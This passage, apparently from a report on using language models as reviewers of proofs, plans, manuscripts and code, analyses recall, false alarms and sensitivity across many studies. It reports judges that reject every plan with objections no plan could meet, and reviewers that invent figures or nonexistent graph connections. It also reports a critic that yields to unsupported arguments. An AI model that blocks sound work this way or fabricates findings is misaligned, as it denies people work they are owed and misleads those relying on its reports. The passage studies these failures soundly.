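The neutral reviewer from the example of 200 items flags 60% of defective items and 10% of clean ones. With three independent checks, recall is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Both rise, as they do under a harsher instruction, but d' also rises, from 1.53 to 2.13, because three independent checks provide more evidence than one. A harsher instruction that reached the same recall with d' unchanged would reject about half of the clean items.

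The formulas assume that repeated checks of a proof are independent, and they overstate both recall and the false-alarm rate whenever the chance of an objection varies from proof to proof. Suppose a model always finds the error in 60% of flawed proofs and never finds it in the other 40%. Its recall is 60% after one check and still 60% after a hundred. False alarms behave the same way, since a convention unfamiliar to the model will draw the same objection every time.

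*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated how strongly such errors are correlated by asking the same model several times which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, the correlation ρ between repeated errors was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. On that benchmark, a formula that assumed independent errors typically mispredicted the accuracy of a majority vote by 7.8 points. Correcting for ρ reduced the error to 0.8 points.

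The correction treats each item as having its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. The same idea extends to a veto. With *s* = 1/ρ − 1 and *m* = (1 − *h*)*s*, three checks all miss a flawed proof with probability

*m*(*m* + 1)(*m* + 2) / [*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)]

Replacing *h* with *f* gives the probability that all three pass a sound proof. The table applies this to the neutral reviewer.

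| Procedure | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral check | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Three checks, independent errors | 94% | 27% | 2.13 |
| Three checks, ρ = 0.7 | 71% | 14% | 1.61 |
| Three checks, ρ = 0.95 | 62% | 11% | 1.54 |
| One harsher check, same d' as the neutral one | 94% | about 50% | 1.53 |

Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a proof, so the correlations for proofs may be higher or lower. At the correlations in the table, though, repetition triples the cost and changes little. Such correlations also explain why the varied prompts of Naik and colleagues did better than one prompt repeated twelve times.

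### Pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues, a different group from Huang and Yang, tested the veto rule on proofs and named it pessimistic verification. It outperformed majority voting, which barely improved on a single check. The difference comes from subtle errors, which most checks miss. If each check has a 30% chance of catching an error, three independent checks catch it 22% of the time by majority vote and 66% of the time by veto. If a step in a sound proof has a 30% chance of drawing a mistaken objection from each check, the same three checks wrongly reject the proof 22% of the time by majority vote and 66% of the time by veto.

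In the best version, the progressive one, a model first reviews the whole proof, then each half with instructions to examine that part closely, then each quarter. The procedure stops as soon as a check reports an error, so a proof goes through at most seven checks in the setting below. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on the 1,000 graded solutions of IMO-GradingBench. The recall of the single check is calculated from the other published figures.

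| | Single check | Progressive veto |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs accepted | 0.917 | 0.850 |
| Recall | about 0.66 | 0.816 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| d' | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the first two rows, rose mainly because the veto corrected the single check's leniency. Removing that bias while keeping d' at its original 1.80 would have raised the score to about 0.816, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the improvement. The rest reflects a small gain in sensitivity, which may come from reading each part more closely.

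False alarms rose much less than they would have if the checks had been independent. The progressive veto rejected 15% of the sound proofs, while seven independent repetitions of the single check would have rejected about 45%. The comparison is rough, because checking a quarter of a proof gives fewer opportunities for a false alarm than checking the whole.

Huang and colleagues also used the veto to decide when a model should revise its own solutions. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without review, 17 with a veto based on twelve plain repetitions of the review, and 22 with a progressive veto. False alarms do less damage in revision than in an accept-or-reject decision, since the model can answer a mistaken objection by explaining the step better. But they can still do harm. The score on one problem fell from 6 to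 4 under both kinds of veto, and on another set of problems the researchers saw the model spoil correct solutions.

### False alarms that were real errors

Part of the fall from 0.917 to 0.850 may reflect errors in the labels rather than a drawback of the veto. Huang and colleagues reread proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the progressive veto had rejected, and sorted each objection as critical, minor or nonsense.

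| Reviewer | Rejections reread | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the ten apparent false alarms from Gemini 3 Pro were critical errors that the annotators had missed. For the small Qwen model, 18 of 20 apparent false alarms were nonsense, so its published false-alarm rate needs almost no correction.

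The correction for GPT-5-mini is large. Of every 100 proofs labelled sound, its progressive veto rejected 15. If half of those contained critical errors, as in the sample, then at most 92.5 of the 100 were really sound and the reviewer wrongly rejected 7.5 of them, or about 8%. If minor slips also justify rejection, the rate is about 3%. A sample of 20 supports only a rough estimate. But the corrected rate is no higher than the 8.3% originally measured for the single check, so the veto may have added far fewer false alarms than the published figures suggest. A full comparison would need the same audit of the single check's rejections.

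Wrong labels therefore distort comparisons of framings as well as individual rates. A stricter reviewer rejects more of the proofs labelled sound, and if it is a strong model, some of the extra rejections will be right. Published results then overstate how much strictness raises a strong model's false-alarm rate. But wrong labels could fully explain the rise of 55 points or more in GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate under GIMO only if the graders had mislabelled over half of the proofs they passed.

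The audit favours the reviewer. The researchers read each proof with an objection in front of them, which may have swayed them, and they concentrated on one kind of disagreement. If graders had also marked some sound proofs as flawed, a reviewer that rejected those proofs would have scored hits for defects that didn't exist. A team that audits its own labels needs to sample both kinds of disagreement.

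Results also depend on how strictly the proofs were graded. Naik and colleagues and Huang and colleagues count a proof as sound only if it received all seven points, so one that lost a single point for a thin explanation counts as flawed. When Naik and colleagues also counted six-point proofs as sound, balanced accuracy changed for most models, although the combined prompts still helped. If a benchmark labels such gaps as defects, a strict reviewer gets credit for objections that would count as false alarms on a more lenient benchmark.

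### Checking one step at a time

Several methods try to improve detection by giving the reviewer less to read at once. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks whether each argument establishes its conclusion, assuming that any results the argument uses from other modules are correct. A final model call, the calibrator, receives all the objections and a description of how strict to be, and decides which objections count.

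This modular method separates looking for faults from judging how serious they are, so a team can change its strictness without changing the search. On 200 competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the faulty steps with either this method or an ordinary prompt, when each ran eight times under a veto. But the modular method raised fewer false objections per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors, it found more of the 109 known errors and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Lowering the criterion could not have produced fewer false objections while finding at least as many errors.

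*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) requires the reviewer to expand each step of a proof into a detailed derivation and record whether each ingredient comes from the proof itself, outside literature, or basic logic and algebra. For outside results, the reviewer must give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the result applies. A step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" only when the derivation is complete. It becomes "flawed" only if the reviewer can show a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference.

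A second check then determines whether the fault is real or a quibble about wording or convention. This check covers only objections, so it doesn't catch mistaken approvals. The procedure accepts a proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if the second check confirms a flaw, or if five further attempts in a row make no progress on the open steps.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level problems, and compared it with three simpler reviewers. The reviewer had to reject a flawed proof and locate a faulty step in it. The table gives averages over three trials.

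| Reviewer | Sound proofs passed, of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding each step | 8 | 10 |

The step-level method caught all ten flawed proofs but also rejected three sound ones. It gave 18 correct verdicts, the same number as the simpler reviewer that read one sentence at a time. The set of proofs was small, and the step-level method caught only one more flawed proof than the simpler reviewer and rejected only one more sound one. On average, the reviewer told to be strict caught a third of a flawed proof more than the plain GPT-5.4 reviewer and passed one fewer sound proof, but the two also used different models.

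The simpler reviewers raised pedantic objections to sound proofs, such as complaints about unexplained standard notation. The step-level method's three rejections were also about conventions, but more specialised ones. One proof relied on a certain subgroup being linear, meaning its elements can be written as matrices. Specialists take this for granted, though the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two proofs, both of the same problem, divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem called positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, but specialists assume that the kernels in this problem do not.

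These objections are literally correct, and a softer tone would not have answered them. More information resolved at least one of them, because the reviewer passed the proof about the subgroup when Sun supplied the problem's initial conditions and a reference solution. A team that reviews specialised work can list its field's conventions in the prompt, just as the requirement in the `last_entries` example specifies that the log is always a list.

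Sun's separate labels for open and flawed steps also help whoever receives the review, because a false step needs a correction, while a step the reviewer could not confirm needs a sentence of explanation or a reference. The final verdict here merges the two labels, so it doesn't show whether the problem is an error or a gap.

In a side test, Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether each proof was correct, and its verdicts on all 21 proofs were right. The word "nontrivial" may have mattered, since it pushes the reviewer to search without inviting complaints about routine omissions. But the proofs and expert comments on them were already public, and Sun suspects the model had seen them in training.

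### Where graders now stand

Two larger studies compare current model graders with human experts. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that models had written for university-level problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows for small flaws in exposition. By the experts' scores, 67.7% of the proofs passed.

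Each judge's false-alarm rate can be calculated from its published overall pass rate, the published share of flawed proofs it passed, and the experts' pass rate. This calculation reproduces the published 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 62.0% | about 9% | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 12.3% | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.2% | about 2% | 1.30 | 1.32 |

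All three judges were too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs, but its d' is close to DeepSeek-V3's, so the two differ mostly in their criterion. A stricter instruction could help judges like these.

However, a single instruction may not suit every subject. DeepSeek-V3 marked proofs in complex analysis 0.14 points lower than experts did, but in other fields it was too generous by as much as 0.20. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the harshness to steps that specialists leave implicit when they evaluate standard integrals. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, several judges rewarded arguments that only looked rigorous. An instruction to be stricter would improve grading in combinatorics but worsen it in complex analysis. One of the specialised prompts from Naik and colleagues varies its instructions by subject, telling the judge to be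 lenient about computations in geometry and strict about missing cases in combinatorics and number theory.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that more detailed instructions have little effect. The test is weaker than it sounds because the experts graded only by the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one would have agreed with them less. The change also concerned which theorems a student may use, and a rule about gaps or doubt might have had more effect.

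*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on grading solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers took correct solutions and planted errors in most of them, and experts scored the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Logical gaps were the most common type of error, at 35% of the labels. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large differences most. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the expert scores, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

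The extra material also changed how harsh the models were. Most gave too many points when they had the marking scheme, and many gave too few when they didn't. Without it, one configuration of DeepSeek-V3.2 went from an average of 2.1 points too generous to 2.8 points too harsh, and both tested configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became harsher, by smaller amounts. If a team tunes its prompt with reference solutions and then reviews new work without them, a prompt written to correct leniency could make an already harsh reviewer harsher.

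The experts gave identical scores to only 58% of the solutions and scores within one point of each other to 85%. Some disagreements between a model and a human grader therefore have no right answer, particularly those over a gap in the proof. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026 as graders. Those models may be better at finding errors, but they will still need a standard for how much a proof is allowed to leave out.

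## Reviewing plans and research manuscripts

A reviewer can check some plans much as it would check a program, because written rules determine whether each step will work. The merit of other plans depends on judgement and on events that haven't happened yet. An adversarial instruction is riskier with these plans, because a reviewer told to find fault can nearly always name something that might go wrong.

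### Broken rules and possible risks

Blocksworld, a standard test of automated planning, has a hand that moves one block at a time. Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The plan is to take A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and stack it on A. The rules let the hand pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. A reviewer might object that the hand cannot pick up B because A is on top of it. This objection is wrong because the first step removed A, as anyone can confirm by tracking the blocks.

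Suppose a small company plans to move its customer database to a new provider on a Sunday night. It will rehearse the move first and keep the old copy for a week in case something goes wrong. A reviewer objects that the plan doesn't guarantee that the new provider will be working on Monday. No plan could guarantee that, and the old provider might fail on Monday too, so the objection gives the company no reason to prefer a different plan. A better reviewer might notice that the old copy receives no new orders after Sunday, so switching back on Wednesday would lose three days of orders. The company can fix this defect by copying new orders to both databases.

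Many objections, such as a complaint that the rehearsal is too short, fall between these two. A risk is a defect only if it is likely and serious enough to justify changing the plan, and there is no fixed threshold for that. A hostile reviewer can set the threshold so low that nearly any risk counts as a defect. The plan's outcome may not show whether the objection was right either, because luck can make a good plan fail or a careless one succeed.

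### Checking each step against the rules

Early experiments on checkable plans were discouraging. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had a model write Blocksworld plans and another model call review them, for up to 15 rounds or until the reviewer approved. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and the reviewer had approved 38 of those. It had rejected only one of the 55 valid plans. These figures overstate the reviewer's leniency, because the model replaced plans that the reviewer rejected, so the invalid plans it caught were usually missing from the final count.

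*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that GPT-4's reviews of its own work raised its success rate on Blocksworld from 40% to 55% but lowered it on three other tasks.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by telling the critic exactly how to check a plan. For each action, the critic had to look up the preconditions (what must be true before the action), verify them, and write down the resulting state. They then removed parts of this prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and critic.

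| Critic's instructions | Correct first plans | Correct final plans | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the task and three-step check of each action | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three steps | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

Each round takes one call to write a plan and one to review it, so the last critic reviewed about 1.7 plans per problem and the first about three. The detailed check therefore made the critic reject more plans. The critic still seems to have distinguished valid plans from invalid ones, because Bohnet and colleagues report that wrong rejections were very rare and most of its remaining errors were approvals of invalid plans.

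A critic can still add a false reason to a correct verdict. In one published example, the critic correctly rejected a plan at the ninth step, which picks up block b2, because the sixth step had put b3 on top of b2. It also wrongly claimed that b2 was not on the table, where the fourth step had put it.

Newer models explain only part of the progress since 2023. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the 2024 study's critique prompts and described the tasks in ordinary English, self-critique raised the success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With a formal description of the tasks and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the rate rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Their own method, with a majority vote of five critiques, raised it from 49.8% to 89.3%. The same loop reached 91.5% with a program that checked every plan perfectly.

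Adding a critic doesn't always help, even when every rule is known. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used a second call to the same model to review each action before the agent took it. None of the four models, all from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, solved more tasks with the critic. GPT-4o's success on solvable tasks fell from 40.0% to 35.0%. Across the models, illegal actions ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. The share of runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% without the critic to 15.0% with it.

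The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not query the current state, so it had little independent evidence. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did not count how many of the rejected actions were legal. The extra timeouts may therefore come from false alarms, or from correct rejections that the agent failed to act on.

### Judging household tasks

Rules can determine whether a robot is able to pick up a plate, but whether it should do so depends on the goal. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), language models judged 100 recorded action sequences for household tasks such as making a sandwich. The recordings came from people controlling a simulated robot and contained many mistakes. The models flagged unnecessary, contradictory or missing actions, and the researchers compared these flags with human annotations.

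The last column of the table follows from the published recall and precision.

| Judge, single pass | Recall | Precision | Spurious flags per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 13 |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | 9 |

In a second test, a planner revised each sequence and the judge reviewed it again, for up to five rounds. The paper's headline result of "up to 90% recall and 100% precision" combines figures from two different judges. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, but its precision fell to 80%, or about 22 false alarms per 100 real errors. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found at most 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision when it also served as the planner.

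These are good results for reviewers with no hostile instruction, though precision would probably be lower on recordings with fewer mistakes. Some of the false alarms came from misjudging an action's purpose. While setting a dinner table, one person put down a plate and picked it up again, and a judge wrongly called the second pick-up unnecessary.

### A judge that rejected every plan

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested a plan judge on questions that require linking four facts from different paragraphs. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, planned how to look up the facts, then judged whether the steps would answer the question if each succeeded. If the judge kept rejecting the plans, the system stopped planning and worked on the question directly.

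The judge rejected every plan for all five questions. It repeatedly objected that the plan "does not guarantee that X is the same as Y". No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no revision could have met this objection. The complaint resembles the one about the new database provider, and the overseers of restaurant recommendations made a similar mistake when they treated "not proven" as "wrong".

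Yet the rejections appeared to help. Among the pilot's runs with automatic checks, 1 of the 12 that executed a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 without a plan. If every failed run means a bad plan, a judge that rejected all 12 executed plans would have been right 11 times (92%), even though its verdicts would not distinguish the good plan from the bad ones.

The plans also failed for reasons unrelated to the judge's objection. Some spread 12 steps over four subtasks, which left no room to repeat a failed search. Others carried a wrong answer from an early subtask into the later ones.

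The pilot used only five questions and one model, and many of the runs are repeats with the same result. The 12 successes without a plan came from four questions, each answered three times. Afoud and Wu draw no statistical conclusions from the pilot, and it can't show that planning is harmful in general or that the judge recognised bad plans.

The 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues shows the same pattern in a larger sample. The table compares GPT-4's verdicts on proposed solutions with those of a reviewer that rejects everything. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld has the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the names of its actions and conditions. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers to make 24.

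| Task | Solutions reviewed | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 500 | 93.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 500 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Game of 24 | 4,100 | 89.6% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% |

On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 gave just one more correct verdict than a reviewer that rejected all 500 plans. On graph colouring it did worse than such a reviewer, and it often cited nonexistent connections in its objections. It clearly told good solutions from bad ones only in the Game of 24.

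Whether blanket rejection does harm depends partly on what replaces the rejected work. In the VReAct pilot, the system fell back on a method that worked better than its plans. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 had to replace each rejected solution with a new one, so it threw away the few that were right. Its success rate fell from 4% to 0% on Mystery Blocksworld and from 16% to 2% on graph colouring.

### A devil's advocate for plans

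None of these plan studies gave the reviewer a devil's-advocate or skeptic role and measured both missed defects and false alarms, so they can't show whether hostility would help a plan reviewer. The closest evidence is the experiment by Ho and colleagues on research proposals, which are plans that depend on judgement. In that experiment, a harsher burden of proof increased suspicion without improving sensitivity.

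Until someone runs that experiment, a team that wants a devil's advocate could require each objection to name the step at risk, the event that would make it fail, and a change that would improve the plan. The warning about lost orders meets all three requirements, but the complaint about the new provider doesn't meet the last. That last requirement might suppress a valid objection to a plan that nobody knows how to improve, so it needs testing too.

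### Cross-checking a manuscript

Reviewing a research manuscript involves both checks, such as whether the abstract and the results give the same number, and judgements, such as whether the work is important. Experiments with planted errors mainly test how well a reviewer does the checks.

For the August 2026 audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. One error changed the speed-up in the abstract to 2.5 times but left it at 2.25 in the results. Alharbi confirmed that a reader could detect each error from the rest of the manuscript. Two open-weight models reviewed the manuscripts under a natural prompt and under one that told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and claims about figures against the figures.

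The table shows the share of planted errors detected under the natural prompt and then the verification prompt.

| Model | Text only | Text with figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11% → 22% | 6% → 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | 18% → 25% | 14% → 25% |

The verification prompt helped in every case. It specified which parts of the paper to compare, without casting the reviewer as an opponent. Even with this prompt, the models missed at least three quarters of the errors.

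The audit did not measure false alarms. The models reviewed clean manuscripts only under the natural prompt, and Alharbi used those reviews to study scores. The verification prompt may therefore have added many spurious objections or none. The models did invent some content, since half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had not received.

The models did score papers leniently. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, while both models gave them about 7 when they saw only the text. However, instructing the models to score more harshly might correct the ratings without exposing any of the planted mistakes.

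### Planted errors and spurious findings

The November 2026 benchmark *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports more recent detection rates and counts spurious findings. It contains 357 errors planted across 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, ranging from a changed decimal to a reversed conclusion. The reviewers also received a copy of each paper without planted errors.

The table gives results for three prompts on the astrophysics papers. The shortest was a one-sentence request for a referee report. A 471-word prompt listed citations, numbers, mathematics and internal consistency as areas to check. The longest, at nearly 6,000 words, also explained how to check them. Each cell gives the share of planted errors detected, then the share of flags on the unaltered papers that adjudicators judged false. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.7 with tools for running code and retrieving papers.

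| Reviewer | One sentence | Areas named | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% / 7.4% | 53.1% / 16.7% | 61.0% / 3.5% |

Naming the areas to check raised detection for every reviewer, but it also raised the share of false flags, mostly through mistaken objections to mathematics. The full procedure brought that share back down, and detection stayed at least as high as with the areas prompt for every reviewer except GPT-5.5. In Claude Code, the model wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers with the full procedure, compared with none with the one-sentence prompt, and its detection of numerical errors rose from 42.2% to 91.1%.

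The pattern was weaker on the machine-learning papers. With the full procedure, GPT-5.5 had the highest detection rate in the benchmark, 81.1%, but 11% to 23% of the three single models' flags were false, about the same as when the prompt only named the areas.

Skepthical, which the same researchers built, combines several models with computer algebra, code and retrieved citations. It detected 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 76.7% in the machine learning papers. On the unaltered papers, about three of its 106 flags in astrophysics and about four of its 99 in machine learning were false, or roughly one false flag for every four papers. The comparison may favour Skepthical, because the researchers used its own mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags were false.

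The counts of false flags are also less certain than the detection rates. Adjudicators had a record of each planted error, and their votes on whether a review had found it correlated at 0.90 or more. They had no such record for general objections to the unaltered papers, where the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 and no human checked the verdicts.

Before the adjudication, another model selected only the clear objections from each review and left out those that were tentative or open to interpretation. The false-flag rates therefore exclude many objections about matters of judgement, such as whether an experiment is convincing or a risk is acceptable. A reviewer given a hostile role could raise many more of these without changing the published rates.

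## Checking the objections before acting on them

Before sending a hostile reviewer's findings to the work's author, a team can pass each one to a validator, a second check that decides whether the objection is real. The validator judges only the findings it is given. For the `last_entries` change, it would receive the three findings one at a time and try to refute each. It should fail to refute the finding about n = 0 and succeed with the other two.

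With two stages, the reviewer and the validator can have opposite biases. A suspicious reviewer finds more defects, and a demanding validator removes many of the false alarms that come with them. Asking one model to be both thorough and careful may not be enough. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a model searched coding sessions for episodes in which a coding agent went against its developer's wishes. The prompt required evidence and put precision ahead of recall. When the researchers checked 100 records by hand, they still found systematic errors, such as objections to behaviour that had not bothered the developer, so they added a second pass to judge whether the evidence supported each record.

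### What survives from one batch

Suppose a batch of pull requests contains 40 real defects. A hostile reviewer reports 30 of them, along with 120 spurious findings. The validator keeps 90% of the real findings and 15% of the spurious ones.

| | Hostile reviewer alone | After the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 30 | 27 |
| Spurious findings | 120 | 18 |
| Recall | 75% | 67.5% |
| Precision | 20% | 60% |

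If the validator keeps a share *a* of the real findings and a share *b* of the spurious ones, it multiplies the ratio of real to spurious findings by *a*/*b*. Here *a*/*b* is 6, so the ratio rises from 1:4 to 6:4. A validator that discarded findings at random would have *a* equal to *b*, so it would lower recall without changing precision.

Recall after validation is the reviewer's recall multiplied by *a*. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, validation cannot raise recall or recover a defect that the reviewer never reported. Validation is useful when it lets a team use a more suspicious reviewer than it could otherwise tolerate. Suppose a neutral reviewer working alone reports 22 of the 40 defects and 25 spurious findings. Its recall of 55% and precision of 47% are both lower than those of the two stages together.

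Precision alone can't show whether the validator works well. A validator that kept only 60% of the real findings and 10% of the spurious ones would leave 18 real and 12 spurious. Precision would again be 60%, but recall would be 45%, lower than the neutral reviewer's. VulTrial's defender failed this way after its extra training, when recall fell along with false alarms.

If the team rejects any item with at least one surviving finding, each additional spurious finding also raises the chance of rejecting a clean item. A clean change that drew four spurious findings, each with an independent 15% chance of surviving, would be rejected 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴). A validator built on the same model as the reviewer may accept the same persuasive mistakes, in which case *b* is highest for the spurious findings that are hardest for a developer to dismiss.

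### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Abhinav Agarwal, April 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. The final procedure for security defects had five steps.

1. Several agents search different parts of the code. For each candidate defect, they must also explain why it might not be exploitable.
2. One agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability, and two argue that it is not. The two opponents see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. The candidate survives only if the advocate offers a plausible attack and neither opponent refutes it from the code.
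3. Two advocates and three opponents repeat the argument. Some know the earlier discussion and others start fresh.
4. An agent runs a test. No candidate goes to the software's maintainers without one.
5. A model from another developer criticises the candidate, working from a short summary.

The process discarded about 135 of some 171 candidates, or 79%. In the two later campaigns, which used the settled procedure, it discarded 25 of 30, or 83%. Agarwal attributes most of the discards to the arguments. The first round removed about 63% of the candidates, and the second removed about 42% of the rest. Those rates account for about 134 discards, but Agarwal credits the outside model with about five more, which would bring the total to about 139 instead of 135. The rates for individual stages are therefore rough, as expected when one person reconstructs figures afterwards.

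A high discard rate doesn't show that a validator is accurate, because a validator that discarded everything would have a rate of 100%. How outsiders responded to the reports is better evidence. The campaign led to four catalogued vulnerabilities and eight other security fixes that maintainers merged. These twelve results equal about a third of the roughly 36 surviving candidates, and other reports were still awaiting a decision.

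The most instructive mistake came before the test was compulsory, when ten dedicated reviewers, including one from a stronger class of model, all confirmed a "padding oracle" in OpenSSL. An attacker exploits this kind of flaw by sending altered versions of an encrypted message and learning from the program's responses which of them decrypt to correctly formatted data. With enough responses, the attacker can recover the message.

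All the reviewers had assumed that correctly formatted data contains the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have the right format contains a wrong key. The wrong key fails an integrity check, so the attacker sees the same response as for a badly formatted message. Another agent, which had not followed the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The cases with wrong keys returned identical values, which showed that the supposed vulnerability did not exist. Adding more reviewers would probably not have helped, since all the existing ones had reasoned from the same false assumption.

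The reviewers could also be unanimous in rejecting a real flaw. They discarded an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them, and a separate agent, assigned to try other values for the parameters behind the overflow, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The reviewers had ruled out only one way of triggering the overflow but treated the flaw itself as disproved. It is now a catalogued vulnerability, CVE-2026-41254.

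Nobody knows how many of the other discarded candidates were real, because Agarwal did not measure recall. A single operator with expertise in the field ran the search, kept changing the procedure and could overrule the agents. Agarwal also did not test the procedure with one stage removed at a time, so we can't tell how much the hostile instructions contributed compared with the tests, the fresh contexts or the second model family.

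### When the critic gives in

In *Adversarial Review*, from August 2026, Qiu and Gill use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both reviewer and critic. The critic checks whether each issue in the review is a real bug and also names bugs the reviewer missed, so it can raise recall but can also add spurious findings of its own. The reviewer answers the critic, and the two continue until they agree, for up to five rounds.

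Qiu and Gill tested this on 100 pull requests from *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark that uses human reviewers' comments as its answer key. A judging model matched each system's comments to the human ones. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and one that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
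| Reviewer and critic, original prompts | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompts | 0.533 |

With the original prompts, adding a critic made the reviews worse. Qiu and Gill describe two cases that went wrong in opposite ways. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated, which gave the review an F1 of 0.250.

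In the other case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the review left out a real bug. Both models had been working towards agreement, which they could reach without evidence. F1 was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for the system with three independent reviewers, which caught the bug.

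Under the revised prompts, the reviewer must revise or drop a finding if the critic cites code that contradicts it. If the critic only doubts the finding, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes it, and may not simply back down.

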